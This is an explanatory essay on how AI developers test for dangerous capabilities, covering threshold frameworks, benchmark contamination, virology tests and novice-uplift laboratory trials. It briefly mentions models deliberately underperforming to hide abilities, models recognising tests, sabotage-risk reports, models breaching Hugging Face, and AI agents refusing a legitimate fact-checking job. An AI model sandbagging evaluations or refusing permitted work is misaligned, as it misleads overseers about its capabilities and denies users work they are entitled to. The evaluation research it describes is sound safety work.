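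OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

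Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer", a gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability that is wide enough for the company to respond.

### Why failure tells more than success

Evaluators usually use proxy tasks to rule danger out. Failing an easier proxy task indicates that a model lacks the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't show that the model has it. Similarly, someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who can swim a length probably can't either.

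If every model that can do the dangerous task also passes the proxy test, then a model that fails the proxy can't do the task. A model that passes might still be unable to do it, so passing only means that this test has not ruled the danger out.

Real tests are less certain, so the result changes a probability:

P(D | fail) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, that a dangerous model has a 95% chance of passing, and that a harmless one has a 50% chance. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops to about 2%. If it passes, the probability rises only to about 32%. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any proxy that dangerous models almost always pass and harmless ones often pass.

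The reassurance from a failed test depends heavily on s, the probability that a dangerous model passes. If poor elicitation means that s is only 60%, and nothing else changes, a failure still leaves a 17% probability of danger, so the evaluators would have learned very little.

An easy proxy also stops being useful once every new model passes it. Evaluators then need either a harder test that is closer to the dangerous task or other evidence. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

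### What a rule-out assumes

A model's failure on a proxy test is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the proxy skill. A person who can't swim, for example, can still cross the Channel by ferry. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify the assumption that the skill is required for human misuse, if they understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might reach the same end by a method no human would use.

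The evaluators must also have elicited nearly everything the model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's score jumped when it was run with different software, which shows how far they can fall short. For misuse, they only have to elicit more than attackers can, and the developer can help by giving them a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further on the dangerous task. Ordinary users get only the protected version. The evaluators' advantage largely disappears if somebody steals or publishes the weights.

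In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

Elicitation is harder if a model underperforms on purpose. Further training may bring out a hidden skill when people can supply examples of it, such as known software flaws. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can supply examples of a kind of flaw that humans have never discovered.

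Evaluators must also have thought of the relevant threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published frameworks of 12 companies and scored most of them near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies mostly test for a fixed list of threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Forecasts about the next model also depend on precursors appearing early enough for the next round of tests to catch them. Anthropic's first policy relied on a sixfold buffer in scaling, but the company later conceded that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A precursor and a dangerous skill could also appear together if the same improvement in training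 produces both.

These assumptions are most plausible for an amateur who uses a model through a monitored service. They are less plausible for a state with skilled staff or for anyone who has the weights, and least plausible for a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart therefore want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justification inadequate. The companies' frameworks are less strict, and generally allow a developer that can't rule out a danger to continue if it considers its safeguards strong enough.

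### Safeguards without proof of danger

Companies have several times added safeguards without establishing that a model was dangerous. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the biological and chemical weapons threshold for earlier models, but in May 2025 it decided that it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It released the model with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold.

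Just over a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but a threshold gives less assurance if the company can change the required protections shortly before a model reaches it.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had announced its preparations for this level a month earlier.

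In a more recent case, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. By OpenAI's own assessment, the early warning was right about the capability, and acting on it gave the company a head start of more than three weeks on its safeguards.

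Anthropic went further on 10 November 2026, when it declared a threshold met based on a forecast rather than on what it had observed from current models. Shortly before selling shares to the public, it amended its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

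The policy allows for this, because the threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling in the rate of progress that AI has plausibly helped to cause. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year made training nine times as effective, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a year at double the rate would make it about 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

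Unlike a test of biological knowledge, this threshold concerns an effect, the pace of research, so it shows what can happen when a company tries to wait for an effect. Faster progress becomes visible in new models only after the research behind them is finished, and even then experts may disagree about the data. According to Zinner, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that it had not. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the public evidence in November that it had.

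A forecast avoids the delay but is harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The announcement did not immediately bring specific new safeguards, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Why not wait for evidence of harm?

Supporters of early action point out that safeguards take time to build. Anthropic described its plans for ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it first used them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days after the first Astra warning, reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. If a company waited for proof of danger before starting such work, a dangerous model would be poorly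 protected until the work was finished.

OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It made these changes partly in response to an actual incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, so its August measures are not a pure example of precaution.

Some decisions are also irreversible. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights it has published or that someone has stolen. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues for less concern about models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company can then react. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for published weights and for models that thieves could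 steal. It is also strong for models that could cause harm during internal testing, before there are any outside users to observe.

The remaining reason is that waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers could study drink-driving laws with decades of crash records, and aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this approach may fail for AI because some harms could be global or permanent. That is a good reason not to demand proof of harm before acting, but it doesn't show that any particular threshold is in the right place or that a given test can detect when a model reaches it.

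### Do the published results support the conclusions?

Critics object that companies often draw conclusions that their evaluation reports don't support. A developer may consider a model below the threshold even though it does well on several proxy tasks. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know what score would have changed the developer's mind, and why. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

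Capability thresholds can be vague. AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI's High level for biology leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a threat. Two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had reached that level.

Stelling and colleagues found similar problems across the industry when they scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many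 of the gaps have known solutions.

A company that adds safeguards whenever it is unsure if a model has crossed a capability threshold doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. But it usually still has to show that the model falls below the next threshold. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections, it also concluded that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 standard. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, as High but not Critical.

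Companies can also set out each step of their reasoning, which readers can criticise much more easily than a list of scores followed by a verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

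Some of the evidence will still be secret because detailed results could help attackers or competitors, so companies let outside experts see what the public can't. After seeing the private version of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold for accelerated research. The review therefore supported Anthropic's conclusion about risk more firmly than its conclusion about the threshold.

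Such reviews depend on what the company lets reviewers see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

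## The case that high scores are traces of training

When a developer adds safeguards because of a test score, it assumes that the model used the ability the testers wanted to measure. Sceptics doubt this because language models learn from enormous quantities of text, which can include the test itself, the facts it covers, or thousands of questions in the same style. A model might therefore score highly but be unable to do much outside the test. Similarly, a regular cannabis user can have THC in their blood days after the drug has stopped affecting their driving.

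Training could have raised the score in three ways. The model may have seen the test items, learned the relevant facts without being able to use them, or practiced that format of test. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results, so the objection is easier to assess when critics specify which one they mean.

### Test items seen in training

Researchers call a test contaminated if its questions or answers appeared in a model's training data. A test may be contaminated if the model can complete a question from a fragment, is less accurate on new questions of the same difficulty, or gives correct answers that nobody could work out from the question alone.

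If a model remembers the answers to a share m of the questions, and has the ability to answer a share a of the rest, its score is

S = m + (1 − m)a.

A model with an ability of 50% that remembers a fifth of the answers would score 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5).

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and hidden automatic tests check its repair. OpenAI also tracks programming ability under its Preparedness Framework, so a misleading score could affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

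OpenAI first became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The setting still appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with a rough guess at which version of the software had introduced it.

The company then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit information about it. Further checks ruled out cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code from only a task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word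 for word.

The models had clearly seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish the share that each one remembered. The 31 near-impossible tasks allow a rough estimate of the effect. They make up 6.2% of the set, so if GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory, they added about six points to its score. That is a small part of the 80% or so that the best models were scoring, but it is about as large as the apparent progress of the previous six months, when the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination on this scale wouldn't overturn the finding that these models can program, but it could easily mislead a developer trying to tell whether a new model has just crossed a threshold.

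SWE-bench Verified also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs that didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description had left out. The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model relying on ability alone would struggle to score much above 84%. Near that score, a model gains more from remembering the hidden requirements than from programming better.

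OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found contamination there, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

### Facts without the skill to use them

A model can also answer a new question because it read the relevant fact during training. A person who has read every book about bread may know why a loaf failed to rise and still bake badly. If high scores mostly reflect such knowledge, models should do much better on question sets than on agent tasks in the same subject. They should also struggle to combine facts or interpret messy evidence.

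Some results in biology fit that prediction. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, assessed a model before its release. The model beat every human expert score on the question sets, but SecureBio called its results on agent tasks strong "albeit less conclusive". OpenAI has built a 750-task test of realistic life-science research. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*, the best model passed only 36.1% of the tasks, and AI systems generally did better when given everything as text than when they had to use documents, figures or complex datasets.

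Question sets can hide this weakness when they use evidence that someone has already cleaned up. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. The company built it partly because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

A low score on a harder test doesn't prove that a high score on an easier one came from recall. Agent tasks also require a model to use software, read images and keep track of a long job, and skilled people fail some of them too. The gap between a model's question and task scores is good evidence of recall only if people with similar scores on the questions do better on the tasks.

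OpenAI ran a more direct test before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its current flagship model, in November 2026. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version without safeguards would come up with ideas for new biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways. This is what we would expect from a model that knows many facts but can't do much with them. However, the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary with no specialist knowledge, so a specialist who asked better questions might have got more out of the model.

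Even pure recall could be dangerous, so the comparison with cannabis doesn't hold here. THC left over from last week has little or no effect on a driver, but a procedure that a model has memorized may help someone who doesn't know it. How much it helps depends on whether that person could have found it by searching and whether they can carry it out. Only trials with human users can measure this.

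### Practice on the format

Models may also learn patterns in how tests are written. If question writers tend to make the correct option longer or more carefully qualified than the others, a model that has seen thousands of such questions can pick it without knowing the subject. Testers can detect this by showing the model only the options. A model that still scores well above chance is using clues in the wording. Its score should also fall if the testers rewrite the options or ask for an answer in its own words.

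These checks matter because many tests have design weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined 445 language-model benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning, that their authors had defined vaguely or that researchers define in different ways. Without a clear definition, nobody can say whether skill with the test's format is part of the ability or distorts the measurement of it. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models, so on the rest a difference of two or three points may be chance.

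The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so it can't settle whether any particular dangerous-capability evaluation is valid. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They cite research which found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with models' general ability, so a test labelled as measuring safety may largely measure general ability.

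### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test has had more attention than most tests in biosecurity, and its designers tried to guard against all three problems. The questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, which virologists learn largely by experience. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the designers did not release them openly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full set, including 172 that require the test-taker to interpret an image and are therefore harder to look up with a text search.

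The designers also tested whether looking things up would help by letting expert virologists use the internet. The experts still answered only about 22% correctly, even though the questions were matched to their specialities. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compared 27 models on eight biology tests, likewise found that o3 did twice as well as the experts on questions without images.

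The experts' low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for marking every true one and no false ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the question right is q⁵. Guessing would then succeed only about 3% of the time, so tricks with the format would help little. An expert score of 21.6% would correspond to judging about 74% of the statements correctly. The difference between experts and models is real, but it is smaller for single statements than for whole questions.

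Scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. By the same calculation, the model judged about 91% of statements correctly. It also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts. If shortcuts had contributed much to the original score, the model should have scored lower on the new version, unless its questions are easier in some other way.

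Progress was uneven elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. OpenAI rated the model High for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that it did slightly worse on the company's tests for the High level and slightly better on those for Critical. He worries that the model may have underperformed on purpose, in which case its scores would understate its ability.

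The virology results are hard to explain by contamination or practice on the format, but recall is harder to rule out. The experts' failure shows that a specialist with a web browser can't easily find the answers, but a model has read far more than any specialist. It may have absorbed scattered advice from old theses, laboratory manuals and online discussions. Its score would then measure what it knows about fixing experiments, but still not whether its advice would help a beginner complete one.

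### Tests on unpublished results

The most direct reply to the sceptics is to test models on material that nobody has made public. OpenAI did this with Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Turner, the company collected 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had obtained them in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared them publicly. The model is given a description of the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can use what it learned in training about similar experiments, but it can't have memorised the result from a published paper.

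Private results don't remove every shortcut. Scientists usually test hypotheses they expect to be right, so a model might do well just by giving every hypothesis a high probability. If experiments supported 70% of the hypotheses, a model that always predicted success would be right 70% of the time. A convincing score would have to beat that strategy, and preferably specialists too.

Twenty-one results is also a very small sample. If a model correctly predicted 14 of them, its score would be 67%, but its underlying accuracy could plausibly be between about 45% and 83%. Testing several hypotheses on each experiment would help only a little, because answers about the same experiment are related. Such a test can rule out recall of published results and still be too small to distinguish modest skill from luck.

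SciPredict, a larger test of the same kind, covers physics, biology and chemistry. *SciPredict AI Research Scientist* explains that the test uses only studies that appeared after March 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. Recall therefore can't explain the models' accuracy, which Scale Labs reports was about the same as that of human experts. But the models' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Even when they expressed very high confidence, they were right only about 20% of the time. Experts, by contrast, were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to predict and about 80% on those they thought feasible.

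This difference would matter to someone choosing which experiment to run, because an expert who can recognise the predictable cases can skip some laboratory work, while a person relying on one of these models would have to check nearly everything. The date cut-off protects a test only temporarily, because developers can train later models on the same studies. Bio-Probe will have the same problem once the academics publish their results.

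Bio-Probe also supplies the hypothesis, so it can't show whether a model could have thought of a good one. *Evaluating LLM hypothesis generation in biology is hard* argues that only experiments can determine how good a hypothesis is, and that even wrong ideas are often useful.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports laboratory tests of proteins that the company's models designed by reasoning and writing code. According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to chosen spots on five human proteins. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of attaching. Specialist biology tools still handled some key steps. The model may also have learned from published work on the same targets, but it could not have passed just by repeating a fact, because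 each new protein had to work in the laboratory.

### From a valid score to an estimate of risk

Even a score that doesn't depend on memory or shortcuts measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. Stephen Turner, who works on biosecurity at the University of Virginia and has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed this problem in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review mostly concerns what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner's reading for the review also covered trials with human users, DNA order screening, the removal of knowledge from models, and companies' safety frameworks.

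A score on a question set gives no evidence about whether, for example, a supplier would refuse an order for dangerous DNA, and it does not depend on the user's materials or experience.

Safeguards widen the gap between a model's score and the help it gives ordinary users. SecureBio's virology scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer, and the 61% comes from a version with its automatic biology filters turned off. Both choices make sense for measuring knowledge, but they exclude the effect of the safeguards. When Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused because of the subject matter, and he eventually did the checking by hand.

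Testers may also not know how to interpret results from more realistic tests. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, the outside firm Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. This is much closer to practical work than a question set. Yet OpenAI acknowledged, in a passage Turner quotes, that it had no indicative threshold for a worrying result.

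Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to connect safe tests with dangerous tasks. Researchers would first show that performance on a harmless proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that they can also test safely. They suggest, as a minimum, that the proxy explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results (R² > 0.25). This is a modest standard, since it could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would still have to judge whether a task too dangerous to test is similar enough for the prediction to hold.

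### Which scores the explanation covers

The trace explanation works best for public tests whose answers are also public. Exposure to the answers in training accounts for part of the scores on SWE-bench Verified and makes small gains there almost impossible to interpret. For question sets about published biology, the explanation supports the narrower conclusion that a high score shows knowledge but not practical skill. High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are stronger evidence of capability because its private questions and strict marking make contamination and guessing unlikely, but answering questions still doesn't demonstrate practical skill.

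Recall cannot explain a new protein that attaches to its target, or a correct forecast of an experiment that was unpublished when the model was trained. It also cannot explain how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because they exploited a previously unknown flaw. Sceptics therefore have a better case in biology, where much of the evidence comes from written answers, than in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out the whole task on a computer and testers can see whether the attack worked.

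## Whether high scores predict real help in the laboratory

High scores on biology questions worry developers because a model that can explain why an experiment failed might help a beginner carry one out. Researchers can test this assumption, which concerns the scores' criterion validity, by comparing beginners who have a model with beginners who don't. So far, models have helped people a great deal with tasks on a computer, but much less, if at all, with finishing a long laboratory procedure.

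### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group with only the internet. The models ran without their automatic safety filters, so the filters can't explain the result.

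Participants worked alone in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The list of materials they could order included many they didn't need. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case one that can't reproduce by itself. Two other tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

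The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

Results for the separate tasks were slightly better for the models, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports:

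| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Only the difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was clearer among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). The group with models also completed that task about six days sooner on average.

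Hong and colleagues then split the tasks, apart from measuring liquids, into 22 steps. On 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead.

So few people finished the core tasks that the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a novice without one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest handicap, no effect or a large benefit. The same analysis gave an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. But the researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

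### Large gains on a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio ran a study with similar models but no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks that could take up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI, and novices with models beat those experts on three.

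The critique *Novice Uplift?* points out that the fourfold improvement was a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, which still left people wrong most of the time. These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published multiple probably reflects a statistical adjustment. Strict marking also makes the multiple larger, because several of the question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, gave no credit for partly correct answers. If every question had required people to judge five statements correctly, the same rise would mean judging about 70% of the statements correctly instead of 55%.

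The study also had a weaker design than the Active Site trial. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written tasks, using models for some and not for others. Another 47 people, all of whom could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing or prompting models, and a few found questions from two public sets online. These flaws make the exact multiple doubtful, but they probably don't account for the whole improvement.

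Both studies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models probably don't explain why the results differed. The participants and scoring varied too, but the most obvious difference was the task. Models that scored well on questions helped novices answer questions but mostly didn't help them complete experiments.

This gap has four main explanations: the models may have given bad advice, the participants may have lacked practical skill, they may have used the models poorly, or there may have been too few participants for a real benefit to show.

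### Wrong advice

The best evidence of bad advice comes from the DNA assembly task, the only one in which the group with models did worse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis in which SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks.

Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable method for joining them. A person can make these choices entirely on a computer, so a model with high scores should be able to help with them.

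In the original analysis, the models seemed to have done their job. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of those as requesting the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what people had actually used in their last attempt:

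| People in the group with models | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

By the new count, 31 of the 60 people tried something that could not have worked. Another 17 had a workable combination and method but still failed. The success rate for the practical part of the task rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29).

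The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it gives a rough idea of what better advice could have done. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group.

Better advice on this one task would have had a limited effect on the trial's main result. Only 18% of the group with models produced a virus, one of the three core tasks, so at most 18% could have completed all three. That is still more than three times the 5.2% who did.

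These counts don't show how much of the missing uplift was due to bad advice. Some people may have ignored a correct answer, and the recount covers only the group with models. If people with only the internet made just as many wrong choices, the models at least gave their users no advantage. It seems likely that they did, since Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, although that comparison used the original, more generous definition of correct.

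Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made. The older models were much more likely to go wrong when someone asked a poor question. This part of the null result may therefore already be out of date.

### Tacit skill

A more common explanation is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A model's instructions may leave out what an experienced biologist would notice without thinking.

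The trial gives this explanation some support. More than half of the people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed, although some may have run out of time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

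But practical skill does not seem to have been the main obstacle. If it had been, the models should have helped most with planning and least with manual work, and almost the opposite happened. They gave their largest advantage on growing cells, which was supposed to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge cells by eye. Yet 55% of the people with only the internet succeeded at this task, far more than the researchers had expected. The models gave no advantage on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty was in a choice that people could make on a computer.

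In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) think the word "tacit" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, that following a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They conclude that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse, because so many people already have the basic skills. In 2022, American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences.

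Those figures show that the skills are common, but not that people can easily learn them alone. Most graduates had teachers and several years to practise. The Active Site participants had neither, and after eight weeks most could grow cells but few could do the later core tasks. This fits the estimates of Jia and colleagues fairly well, in which only the most basic skills take less than two months to learn. The real disagreement is over how much a model can replace the teacher. The 2025 trial tested this, but with models that often gave bad advice.

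### Poor use of the models

Participants may also have failed to use the models' full abilities. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in an assessment published by METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. A person who asks vague questions may get little help from a model that could give an expert excellent advice.

The trial showed signs of this. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, though they could have photographed their cells or equipment and asked what was wrong. Some people hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) with them.

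However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people who are struggling probably ask for more help, so comparing heavy and light users could hide a real benefit.

The study by Zhang and colleagues offers stronger evidence that novices used the models poorly. On computer tasks, researchers can also test the models alone, and the models often did better than novices who had access to them. Some novices must have asked the wrong questions, rejected correct answers or mixed them with their own mistakes. Conditions were not always the same. In one task, the novices received a key scientific paper that the models had to find, which would have favoured the novices and makes the result more striking.

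Poor use of a model and bad advice from it are hard to separate. If a participant left out a necessary detail and the model filled it in incorrectly, both contributed to the mistake. A newer model that requests the missing detail, or fills it in correctly more often, could help the same person more, even if that person received no extra training.

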